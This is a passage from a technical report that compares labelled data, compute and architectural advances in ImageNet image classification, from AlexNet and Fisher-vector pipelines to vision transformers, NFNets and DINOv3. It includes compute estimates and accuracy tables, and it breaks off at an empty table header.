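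Donahue and colleagues describe the running time of their network's features as "not exceptional" compared with HOG, which seems hard to reconcile with a 311-fold gap. They ran software on ordinary processors, where HOG doesn't benefit from circuits built for it. That would remove much of the difference in energy per operation, but not the 37-fold difference in the number of operations. They give no timing for HOG, so their remark is weak evidence that the gap was small.

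### Inference compute of later networks

Hernandez and Brown also briefly checked inference compute. Five years after AlexNet, ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with 18 times less compute per image, a halving every 15 months. Three and a half years after ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 matched its accuracy with 10 times less compute per image, a halving every 13 months. These halving times are close to the 16 and 17 months they found for training, but they caution that they had far fewer data points for inference.

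The network that takes the least compute to train often doesn't take the least to run. GoogLeNet reached AlexNet's accuracy with less training compute, but it needs two to three times as much compute per image as AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0 took less compute to train than ShuffleNet v2 but needs 2.8 times as much per image. The 18-fold inference gain also implies a network with about 0.04 billion multiply-adds, less than a third of the 0.14 billion in the ShuffleNets that set training records, so it probably comes from a smaller version of ShuffleNet.

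Desislavov and colleagues instead asked how accurate a network could be with roughly AlexNet's inference compute. They used accuracies for a single patch per image throughout, since averaging predictions over ten patches would multiply the compute by ten. The table gives their results and the most accurate network they considered.

| Network | Year | Top-1 accuracy | GFLOP per image |
|---|---|---|---|
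| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.5% | 1.42 |
| ZFNet | 2013 | 60.2% | 2.34 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 69.8% | 3.00 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 70.6% | 1.14 |
| MobileNetV2 1.4 | 2018 | 74.7% | 1.18 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 2019 | 79.1% | 1.40 |
| NoisyStudent-B1 (extra training data) | 2019 | 81.5% | 1.40 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Meta Pseudo Labels) | 2021 | 90.2% | 1,040 |

Over seven years, accuracy rose by 22.6 points with no increase in inference compute and no extra data. Extra training images added another 2.4 points. They increase the compute needed for training, which is done once, but not the compute needed to classify each image.

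The highest accuracies required much more compute. EfficientNet-L2 used 732 times as much per image as AlexNet. Desislavov and colleagues found that the inference compute used by each year's most accurate network grew exponentially, but that a network with similar accuracy and much lower compute usually followed within a couple of years.

### Energy per image

To convert FLOP to energy, Desislavov and colleagues used

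energy per image = FLOP per image / FLOP per joule

One study estimated FLOP per joule from the speed and rated power of the NVIDIA GPUs available when each network came out. Better hardware slowed the growth in energy use, but the energy per image of each year's most accurate network still rose exponentially. Across all the networks in the study, energy per image stayed almost flat while accuracy improved.

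Their method assumes that GPUs are fully used, so it probably underestimates the energy. An error of the same size for every network would not change the trend, but the error may be larger for designs that use a GPU poorly.

*Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (Yang, Adamek and Armour, 2024) analysed the energy use of 1,200 ImageNet classifiers. The version of the study published the following year, *The Hidden Joules* (Yang and Armour, 2025), reports that additional energy yields steeply diminishing gains in accuracy. Studies remain difficult to compare because, as *WattLayer* (Sardi, Alberi Morel and colleagues, 2026) points out, researchers still lack standard methods for estimating inference energy accurately.

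## Experiments on labelled data and compute as limits

The pipelines and AlexNet learned from the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, so comparing their compute doesn't show how much the photographs mattered. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that until shortly before their paper, most labelled image datasets held only tens of thousands of images. ImageNet and the additional compute might each have achieved little without the other.

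Which of the two was scarcer depends on the method. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would have raised accuracy most. For a method trained on n labelled images with compute C, one can compare the effect of doubling each:

gain from images = accuracy(2n, C) − accuracy(n, C)

gain from compute = accuracy(n, 2C) − accuracy(n, C)

In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted equation, doubling AlexNet's compute adds 1.8 points of top-1 accuracy and doubling its training images adds 0.4, so compute limited its accuracy more than data did. But the same equation gives an accuracy of 58 percent for AlexNet trained on 10,000 images, or ten per label. A network with 60 million weights would almost certainly do far worse, so evidence about small training sets has to come from experiments.

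### Fisher vectors on Flickr photographs

Sánchez and Perronnin downloaded close to a million photographs from 18 groups on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Members of each group collect pictures of one subject, such as cars. They trained Fisher vector classifiers on samples of different sizes and tested them on PASCAL VOC 2007. The table gives mean average precision, with the middle row calculated from the gains they report.

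| Training images | 16 Gaussians | 256 Gaussians | Gain from the longer vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 35.1% | 39.9% | 4.8 |
| 45,000 | 43.9% | 50.4% | 6.5 |
| 926,000 | 44.5% | 55.7% | 11.2 |

Going from 45,000 to 926,000 images added only 0.6 points for the short vector. Lengthening the vector at 45,000 images added 6.5 points and took about 16 times as much computation, so compute was the main limit there. Labels mattered more at 1,800 images, where the short vector gained 8.8 points from 25 times as many images and 4.8 from being lengthened with 16 times as many Gaussians. The long vector still gained 5.3 points between 45,000 and 926,000 images, or about 1.2 per doubling.

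These figures may understate the value of more images. The 45,000-image sample had 2,500 images for each label. The full set had 136,000 for cars but only 2,800 for dining tables, so the classifier for tables had hardly any new examples. Compute also rose with the number of images, because the program had to extract features from each one.

### Networks on small datasets

Neural networks did badly when labelled images were few. A common test was Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, with 30 training images per category. LeCun (2008), in *Deep Learning*, reports that a convolutional network trained only on these labels got 20 percent right. On two versions of NORB, a dataset with many more images per category, networks had error rates of 6.0 and 7.8 percent, compared with 11.6 and 43.3 percent for SVMs. A plain SVM is a weaker baseline than a full pipeline, but the networks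 still did far better on NORB than on Caltech-101. LeCun (2010) says that convolutional networks in general need many labelled samples.

A shortage of labels was only part of the problem. In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) tried many variants of a small network on the same 30 images per category. The lecture slides *Neural networks* reproduce their results, and a research page at NYU gives the figure in the last row.

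| System | Accuracy on Caltech-101 |
|---|---|
| Standard two-stage network | 29.7% |
| With rectification and contrast normalisation | 64.7% |
| The same, with random filters left untrained | 62.9% |
| The same, with unsupervised pretraining | 65.5% |
| SIFT features with an SVM | 64.6% |
| SIFT features with sparse coding | Over 75% |

Rectification replaces each feature with its absolute value, and contrast normalisation rescales it relative to its neighbours. Together they raised accuracy by 35 points with no extra images and little extra arithmetic. The standard network's design therefore limited its accuracy more than labels or compute did. Jarrett and colleagues also tried keeping only the positive part of each feature, as AlexNet's ReLUs later did, and got similar results.

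Training the filters raised accuracy by only 1.8 points over leaving them random, but training mattered more when labels were plentiful. On the smaller version of NORB, the group varied the training set from 20 to 4,860 images for each of five categories. Random and trained filters were about equally accurate with the fewest images, but as images were added, the trained network's error fell to 5.6 percent while the error with random filters stayed high. The redesign also mattered less with the full training set, since a trained network with neither rectification nor normalisation had an error of 6.9 percent.

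The improved network only matched one SIFT pipeline and scored about ten points below another. AlexNet's advantage over pipelines therefore applies at ImageNet's scale, and a compute-equivalent gain measured on ImageNet may not hold for a training set of 3,000 images.

LeCun proposed to deal with scarce labels through unsupervised pretraining, in which a network first learns features from unlabelled images. This added 0.8 points in the 2009 tests. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, written in November 2011, Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues (2016) again report that pretraining adds little once a network has suitable nonlinear steps.

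### More data or better models in object detection

Hand-engineered detectors also did not always improve with more data. In *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2012) studied detectors that slide a template across an image and flag high-scoring locations. A template is a grid of weights for HOG features, and a mixture combines several templates, for example one per viewpoint. They collected a training set about ten times as large as PASCAL's for 11 kinds of object and varied the number of images and templates.

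Accuracy levelled off at about 10 templates and 100 training examples per template. Extra examples sometimes made a detector worse, because standard programs kept the penalty on large weights fixed while the rest of the loss grew with the number of examples. Retuning the penalty solved this, but more data could still hurt if it was too varied for one template. A template trained only on frontal faces outperformed one trained on all faces, and it also made fewer mistakes on the full set of training images (470 compared with 900).

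Changing the model helped much more. The table compares face detectors that used the same HOG features and up to 900 training faces.

| Model | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Mixture of separate templates | 76% |
| Movable parts, inferred by the program | About 80% |
| Templates that share labelled parts | 85% |
| Movable parts, labelled by people | 91% |

A model with movable parts can represent about 10²⁰ arrangements, far more than any training set could contain. Zhu and colleagues concluded that simply enlarging datasets brought little benefit. However, the two best models also used labels for the parts of each face, and much of their apparent advantage therefore came from extra annotation of the same images.

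Like Sánchez and Perronnin's short Fisher vectors, the templates had too little capacity to gain much from more images. In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, a later version of the study, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues conjecture that the greatest gains would come from representations and learning algorithms that use large datasets efficiently. AlexNet had already done roughly this for classification.

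### Overfitting in AlexNet

AlexNet had too few training images for its 60 million weights. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels provide about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per weight. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the network overfitted substantially unless they trained it on random patches and mirror images of the pictures, without which they would have had to use a much smaller network. AlexNet also overfitted substantially without dropout. Dropout lengthened training, so the team was in effect using compute to make up for the shortage of images.

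The network in "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" would also have benefited from more compute. The paper reports that 1.2 million images were enough to train networks too big for one GPU, and that memory and training time were the main limits on the network's size. Two of its results allow a rough comparison of labelled data and compute as limits.

Halving the number of kernels in all but the last convolutional layer raised top-5 error by 1.2 points. By this report's count from the layer sizes, the full network needed 711 million multiply-adds per image, less than twice the smaller network's 385 million. Pretraining on the full collection, with one more convolutional layer, lowered the error by 1.6 points but required more than 12 times as many images and probably increased compute by at least as large a factor.

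Enlarging the network was therefore a better use of resources at this scale than adding images, which agrees with the fitted equation. But the extra images came with a different set of 22,000 labels, and a larger network might have learned more from them. The team did not report AlexNet's accuracy with 10,000 or 100,000 training images. Those results would show how quickly its advantage over pipelines disappears as the dataset shrinks.

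### The cost of ImageNet's labels

ImageNet's makers collected pictures from the web and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. The autumn 2009 version had 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories. Lin and colleagues give a count of 11.2 million for October 2010, and the autumn 2011 release had about 15 million in 22,000 categories. The collection grew by an average of about 8,000 images a day over those two years. Krizhevsky and colleagues credit Fei-Fei Li's team with "a huge effort" but don't say how many workers, hours or dollars it took.

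As an illustration, if three workers each looked at every image for two seconds and earned $2 an hour, labelling the contest's 1.2 million training images would take 2,000 hours and cost $4,000. Labelling all 15 million images would take 25,000 hours and cost $50,000. The real cost may have been much higher, because workers also had to reject pictures that did not fit. AlexNet's two GPUs cost about $1,000, so labelling the images probably cost more than the hardware used to train on them. Lin and colleagues say the expense of labelling was the main reason almost no large public dataset existed before ImageNet.

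Flickr groups provided some free labels, although their members had not sorted pictures for training classifiers. *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Perronnin, Sánchez and Mensink, 2010) compared classifiers trained on these groups with classifiers trained on ImageNet, using hundreds of thousands of images. The Flickr classifiers performed surprisingly well, and combining them with classifiers trained on carefully labelled images improved the results. Slides for the 2010 contest entry by Sánchez and colleagues report 63.3 percent average precision after adding 350,000 Flickr images to the PASCAL VOC 2007 training set. Their system trained on the benchmark's own images with SIFT features alone had scored 58.3 percent.

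Free labels did not cover every category. Sánchez and Perronnin could not find a large enough group for two of PASCAL's 20 labels, "sofa" and "tv", and many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are more obscure.

The pipelines also could not easily process the images already available. Sánchez and Perronnin found it difficult to handle many more than 350,000 images without compressing the features. Lin and colleagues estimated that training SVMs on ImageNet by the methods used for PASCAL would take 250 days, before allowing for limited memory and slow disks. In 2010, compute and storage limited these systems more than labels did, at least for common objects.

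### 300 million noisily labelled images

By 2017 the largest labelled datasets were far larger than ImageNet. JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset, has 300 million images and 375 million labels in 18,291 categories, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). About 20 percent of the labels are wrong.

Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, pretrained networks on this dataset and on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images, then tested them on object detection. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. The improvement came from having more images rather than more kinds of label. *How much data do you need?* (2024) describes a test in which the researchers kept only 941 labels that correspond to ImageNet's and found that the finer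 labels did not explain the gain.

The experiment does not separate the effect of more data from that of more compute. Sun and colleagues compared the networks after four epochs on each subset, so a network with ten times as many images also trained for ten times as many steps. Training on the full dataset took two months on 50 GPUs, or roughly 3,000 GPU-days, compared with 11 for AlexNet on older GPUs. Fully using the 300 million images would also have required larger networks. At this scale, automatic methods had made labels easy enough to obtain that compute was again the tighter limit.

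Properties of a dataset other than its size also affect accuracy. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes JFT-3B, an expanded version of JFT-300M with nearly 3 billion images and semi-automatic labels. A network trained on JFT-3B was more accurate than one of the same size trained on JFT-300M, even before they had processed 300 million images. Neither network had repeated an image by then, so the larger dataset must have had an advantage other than size, such as more varied pictures or better labels.

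By Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates, better algorithms did little to reduce the need for images.

### Learning features without labels

Krizhevsky and colleagues left out unsupervised pretraining to keep their experiments simple, but expected it to help if computing power grew faster than the supply of labels. Such pretraining had added little in Le and colleagues' experiment, but later methods work much better. *DINOv3* (2025) explains that in self-supervised learning, the network trains on an artificial task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing parts of an image.

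Researchers often test the resulting features with a linear probe. They freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on ImageNet's labels, so the labels don't affect the features. The table compares several linear-probe results with a network trained on the labels throughout. All the networks are versions of ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer.

| Method | Labels used to learn the features | Top-1 accuracy |
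|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, 1,600 epochs | None | 68.0% |
| DINO | None | 80.1% |
| ASC, trained on video frames | None | 82.1% |
| DINOv2 | None | 83.2% |
| Ordinary training, 300 epochs | All of ImageNet's | 81.8% |

The first and last rows come from *ViTAMINS* (2026), and DINO's accuracy comes from *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). The masked autoencoder made more than five times as many passes through the images as the network trained with labels, but was nearly 14 points less accurate. The comparison is imperfect because a masked autoencoder processes only part of each image, and a linear probe is a stricter test than training the whole network. Even so, the result suggests that labels considerably reduce the training needed.

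DINOv2 surpassed ordinary training without using labels or captions, but its developers curated a large and varied set of images for it, according to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025). Choosing images is also human work, and *Position* (2026) argues that unlabelled data is not the same as data without human supervision. *Representation Learning with Adaptive Superpixel Coding* (2025) introduces a method, ASC, that partly answers this objection. It reports that ASC was trained on raw, unfiltered video frames and came within 1.1 points of DINOv2. Only ASC's developers have reported this result, so it needs independent confirmation.

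*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports the highest recent linear-probe result, 89.3 percent, but it is less clear that the model was trained without labels. Its training data includes MetaCLIP, a collection of web images paired with text. Such text provides rough labels that people wrote for other reasons, much as Flickr's groups did in 2010.

A model can therefore learn accurate features from photographs without labels, given enough compute, enough images and methods developed after 2012. In 2012, the only known way to reach AlexNet's accuracy was to train on a large labelled dataset.

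### ImageNet or graphics processors

One explanation for the success of neural networks in 2012 is that they had been ready for years and ImageNet finally provided enough examples to train them. Another is that GPUs made it possible to train networks of a useful size. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton have supported both. In the 2017 reprint of their paper, they call the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient", but they also write that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation" than was available in the 1980s.

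The timing counts against the simple form of the first account. The contest's training images were available from 2010, yet pipelines won the first two contests and remained far less accurate than AlexNet with the same labels. Compute also contributed to AlexNet's lead. By the earlier estimate from Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, a network with a ninth of AlexNet's compute would only have matched the Xerox pipeline, so a team that trained one in 2011 might have seen no reason to abandon Fisher vectors.

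The GPU explanation also has a problem, because enough processing power to train one AlexNet already existed. The NEC-UIUC group ran 120 programs at once. At 1 to 5 GFLOP/s each, they could have done AlexNet's training computation in 9 to 45 days if the work could have been divided perfectly. In practice, communication between the machines would have slowed training, and developing the network took many trial runs. GPUs made those trials affordable for a university group. They would have helped much less with Caltech-101, which had too few images to make a large network worthwhile.

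Both accounts also depend on the method having already been finished, but AlexNet relied on ReLUs and on dropout, which was new. Few people in computer vision were working on neural networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

The evidence best fits the view that labelled images and compute were both necessary. If so, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them, because whichever of ImageNet and GPUs was added second would appear to produce the whole gain.

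One group had ImageNet labelled once, and every later team could use the labels without paying for them again, but each team had to supply the compute for its own training runs. Before 2009, the main limit on large networks was probably the supply of labelled images, but in 2012 the main limit for a team that already had the contest images was compute.

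## Experiments with vision transformers and large-scale pretraining

Around 2020, researchers began to replace convolutional networks with transformers, a design from language processing, and to pretrain networks on hundreds of millions of images before training them on ImageNet. The largest training runs came to use thousands of times as much compute as AlexNet's, mainly because of pretraining. In the best controlled experiment, transformers needed only about half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

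### How a vision transformer works

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT). A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in language are words or parts of words. The ViT makes its tokens from square patches of the image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels can be divided into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each with 768 colour values. A learned matrix converts these values into a list of 768 to 1,280 numbers, depending on the size of the network. The network then adds a second learned list of numbers that depends on the patch's position. It also puts an extra token at the front of the sequence, and the final classifier uses only this token.

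Tokens exchange information through attention. For each token i, the network multiplies the token by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then calculates

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

output for token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the length of a query. The weight Aᵢⱼ determines how much token i takes from token j, and each token's weights sum to 1. With only two tokens and scaled products of 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. Each layer does this 12 to 16 times in parallel with different matrices, then passes every token separately through a small fully connected network. The ViT has 12 to 32 of these layers.

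Attention compares every token with every other, so the ViT uses image patches as tokens, rather than pixels, to limit the number of comparisons. With 197 tokens there are about 39,000 pairs, but if each pixel were a token there would be 2.5 billion.

Convolutional networks have two assumptions about images built in. Each kernel covers a small area, which assumes that nearby pixels are related, and the network applies the same kernel everywhere, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has much less of this built in and has to learn such regularities from data. Its attention layers can link any two patches from the start, and before training its position lists contain no information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, neighbouring patches had similar position lists and some of the attention in early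 layers was local, much as in a convolution.

"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" also reports results for a ViT without position embeddings, which treats the image as an unordered bag of patches. In a test with five labelled images per class, accuracy fell only from 64.2 to 61.4 percent. Like the older pipelines, the ViT could get most of its accuracy from the patches without information about their positions.

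### Pretraining budgets in FLOP

The main convolutional rival was Big Transfer (BiT), which Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) had built from very large ResNets. They pretrained the networks on labelled images, then fine-tuned them by continuing the training on the target task. They pretrained the largest, BiT-L, on Google's JFT-300M dataset.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the ViT with BiT-L and with Noisy Student, a large EfficientNet that also used JFT's images but not their labels. They reported pretraining time in core-days on Google's TPUv3 chips. For their own networks they also listed the FLOP, from which we calculated the average speed per core. ViT-L/16, the "Large" version with 16-pixel patches, took 1.57 × 10²¹ FLOP in 680 core-days, or about 27 trillion FLOP per second per core. The larger ViT-H/14 ran at about 20 trillion.

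The convolutional networks may have run more slowly. Doubling a ResNet's width quadruples its compute, so BiT-L's compute can also be estimated from that of a ResNet half as wide in the same study. For the 30 epochs that Dosovitskiy and colleagues mention for BiT, the estimate is about 10²² FLOP, or 11 trillion FLOP per second per core. The estimates for the two convolutional networks therefore assume a speed of 11 to 27 trillion FLOP per second per core.

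| Network | Pretraining images | Top-1 accuracy | Core-days | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 85.3% | 230 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1,000 |
| ViT-L/16 | 300 million (JFT) | 87.8% | 680 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 3,300 |
| ViT-H/14 | 300 million (JFT) | 88.6% | 2,500 | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 9,100 |
| BiT-L | 300 million (JFT) | 87.5% | 9,900 | 1 × 10²² to 2.3 × 10²² | 21,000 to 49,000 |
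| Noisy Student | 300 million (JFT, no labels) | 88.4% | 12,300 | 1.2 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²² | 26,000 to 60,000 |

ViT-L/16 was slightly more accurate than BiT-L and took a fifteenth as many core-days to train. This comparison overstates the effect of the architecture because the models also differed in training schedule and optimiser, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out.

### Transformers, ResNets and hybrids with the same data

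To control for such differences, they pretrained seven ResNets and several transformers on JFT-300M with the same optimiser, for 7 or 14 epochs. They concluded that transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute to reach the same average accuracy on five benchmarks.

The compute-equivalent gain on ImageNet alone can be calculated from their results. The values in the fourth column are interpolated between their ResNets, assuming that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

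| Transformer | Top-1 accuracy | Compute (FLOP) | ResNet compute for the same accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 80.7% | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 9.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 84.4% | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 |
| ViT-L/16, 7 epochs | 86.3% | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/16, 14 epochs | 87.1% | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 2.0 |

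The gain stays near 2 while compute grows 28-fold, which gives little support to the idea that transformers made the compute-accuracy curve steeper. The gain is also small compared with the 44-fold reduction in compute that Hernandez and Brown measured between AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0.

A hybrid passes the image through part of a ResNet and gives the resulting features to a transformer. One hybrid reached 84.9 percent with 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By the same interpolation, a pure transformer would have needed 2.7 times as much compute, and a ResNet 5 times as much. At 87.1 percent, the largest hybrid took slightly more compute than the pure transformer. Built-in convolutions greatly reduced the compute needed in small training runs but not in the largest. This surprised the researchers, who had expected convolutions to help at every size.

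### Where the order reverses

The ranking of transformers and ResNets also depends on the number of pretraining images. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning for two transformers.

| Pretraining images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million (JFT) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When pretrained on ImageNet alone, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and BiT's ResNets beat both. With JFT, the larger transformer beat the smaller one by three points, and transformers overtook the ResNets. The smaller transformer barely improved when the pretraining set grew from 14 million to 303 million images, so the extra data helped only if the network was large enough.

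Dosovitskiy and colleagues located the reversal more closely with random subsets of JFT. ViT-B/32 takes about as much computation as a ResNet-50, but was much less accurate than the ResNet with 9 million images and more accurate with 90 million. The same pattern held between ViT-L/16 and a wider, deeper ResNet. The researchers deliberately added no further regularisation (techniques that reduce overfitting) for these subsets, so a better training recipe could move the point where the reversal occurs.

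### Changing only the training recipe

In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the architecture of ViT-B, trained it only on ImageNet, and changed the training method. *A Survey on Cell Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification* (2024) lists the main parts of the new method as heavy random alteration of the images, the AdamW optimiser, and stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. The resulting model, DeiT, reached 83.1 percent accuracy after less than three days of training on one machine with 8 GPUs, according to *MultiNet with Transformers* (2023).

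DeiT scored 5 points higher than Dosovitskiy and colleagues got from the same architecture and images, and only 1 point lower than they got by pretraining it on JFT. If DeiT trained for 300 epochs, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ImageNet networks did, it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a fifth of the JFT run. Better regularisation therefore removed part of the transformer's apparent need for huge datasets. The same survey cites a study by Steiner and colleagues, which found that well-tuned regularisation and image alteration could generally improve accuracy as much as using about ten times as much training data.

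Touvron and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate another network's answers, a technique called distillation. The transformers became more accurate when they imitated a convolutional network than when they imitated a transformer of comparable accuracy. This may be because imitating a convolutional network gives a transformer some of the assumptions it otherwise lacks.

New training recipes also improved convolutional networks. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) raised the accuracy of the 2015 ResNet-50 to 80.4 percent without changing its architecture, using only ImageNet's images. MLPerf's target for the same network is 75.9 percent. The new recipe used more compute, which accounts for part of the gain.

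This result suggests that the ResNets in the 2020 comparison could have scored higher. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached only 77.5 percent after pretraining on JFT, or 78.2 percent with a different optimiser, although it was trained on more than 200 times as many distinct images. The two architectures perform similarly when both are trained with a modern recipe on ImageNet alone. DeiT-Small, a transformer that uses roughly the same compute per image as ResNet-50, scores about 80 percent.

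*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) extends this to network design. It presents ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that competes with leading vision transformers. Many of its design choices were already known individually, but no one had examined them together.

### Convolutional networks with transformer-sized budgets

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) compared the architectures at the largest compute budgets in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pretrained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on JFT-4B, a version of Google's dataset with about 4 billion labelled images. They tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate and did not change the architecture. The error on held-out JFT images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes across budgets from 400 to 110,000 TPUv4 core-hours, much as it does for language models.

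They then fine-tuned the NFNets on ImageNet and compared them with published transformers of similar cost.

| Network | Type | Top-1 accuracy | TPUv4 core-hours | TPUv3 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 | 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 | Over 500,000 |

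The first three are nearly equal in accuracy, but their order by compute time depends on the chip. The NFNet takes the least time on TPUv4, for which its developers optimised it, and the most on TPUv3. (Smith and colleagues give its TPUv3 time as 250 hours, which must mean 250,000.) At the speeds assumed above, 250,000 TPUv3 core-hours is 1 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 20,000 to 50,000 times AlexNet's compute.

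This comparison holds pretraining compute and the type of data roughly fixed. It is less controlled than the 2020 study, because other groups had trained the transformers, and on a slightly smaller version of JFT. But it uses a strong, well-tuned convolutional network, which the 2020 study arguably did not, so the twofold gain may partly reflect weak ResNets.

The effect of scale is much clearer. The best NFNet without extra data reached 86.8 percent, 3.6 points below the best pretrained one. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated that compute contributed more than algorithms to the improvement from ResNet-50 to BiT-L.

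Pretraining did not reduce the compute needed to reach accuracies that were possible with ImageNet alone. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ResNet-50 took 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of pretraining to reach 77.5 percent. MosaicML's early recipes trained the same network to about 76 percent with less than a fiftieth as much compute, roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (counting multiplications and additions separately). No such comparison is possible near 90 percent, because every network considered here that reached that accuracy used extra images. As in 2012, the method that used more compute made sense mainly for accuracies that the other had not reached.

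### DINOv3 and later models

Newer models are harder to place on this curve because their developers did not build them mainly for ImageNet. *DINOv3* describes a 6.7-billion-parameter transformer that Meta trained without labels in 2025. The training program makes two large crops and eight small ones from each image. The network learns to produce outputs that agree with those of a "teacher" network given different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the network's own. The network also learns to predict the teacher's features for patches hidden from it.

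The choice of training images affected accuracy even at constant compute. Meta started with about 17 billion Instagram images and selected 1.7 billion to cover many subjects evenly. It mixed these with images similar to those in existing benchmarks, and used ImageNet images without their labels for 10 percent of the training. In trial runs of 200,000 steps, this mixture gave 87.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8 percent for unselected images.

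After the full training run, a linear classifier on the frozen features reached 88.4 percent accuracy. In the same test, the Perception Encoder, which learned from images paired with text, reached 89.3 percent, and DINOv2, the previous model in the series, reached 87.3 percent.

Meta published the training time, 61,440 hours on H100 GPUs, and enough detail for an original estimate of compute. Each parameter takes about 6 FLOP per token, including the backward pass. With 3.7 million tokens per step and 1 million steps,

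pretraining compute = 6 × (6.7 × 10⁹) × (3.7 × 10⁶) × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

This figure is about 300,000 times AlexNet's compute and excludes the teacher's computation. It implies that each GPU sustained 6.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about two thirds of an H100's 16-bit peak. That rate is high for a training run, so Meta may have done some of the arithmetic at lower precision.

ViT-H/14 had reached 88.6 percent on ImageNet five years before DINOv3, with about 1/35 of the compute. It had the advantages of labeled training data and full fine-tuning, but DINOv3 would still have been a poor use of compute for anyone who wanted only ImageNet accuracy.

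Meta spent part of the run on other abilities. After about 200,000 steps, ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but the features of individual patches became worse for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel. Meta therefore followed the main run with a refinement stage that uses Gram anchoring, an extra loss equal to

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where the rows of X_S are the network's current patch features and those of X_G come from an earlier checkpoint. This keeps the similarities between patches close to their earlier values while allowing the features themselves to change. In one test it raised a segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy slipped from 88.2 to about 88 percent.

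In 2026, *Xray-Visual Models* reported 89.1 percent for a model trained only on its developers' own data, below their best result of 89.3 percent. The paper also claims four times the efficiency of standard encoders such as the Perception Encoder. Linear-probe accuracy has therefore improved only slightly, and all these results are below the 90.4 percent that a fine-tuned NFNet reached in 2023.

### The compute needed to adapt a pretrained model

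A team that downloads a finished model needs compute only to adapt it. If the model stays frozen, adapting it works much as it did in the pipelines of 2011. *CanViT* (2026) describes training ImageNet classifiers for five smaller versions of DINOv3 by computing the features, saving them to disk, and then training a linear classifier on them. The classifiers matched or beat Meta's reported accuracies.

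Nearly all the compute goes into extracting the features, because training a linear classifier on DINOv3's 4,096 features takes only about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per epoch. The table gives the estimated compute for one pass over ImageNet's training images at 512 × 512 pixels. The accuracies are measured against ReaL, a corrected set of ImageNet labels, and the lower ones are several points higher than ordinary top-1 accuracies.

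| Version | Parameters | Accuracy (ReaL) | Feature extraction (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
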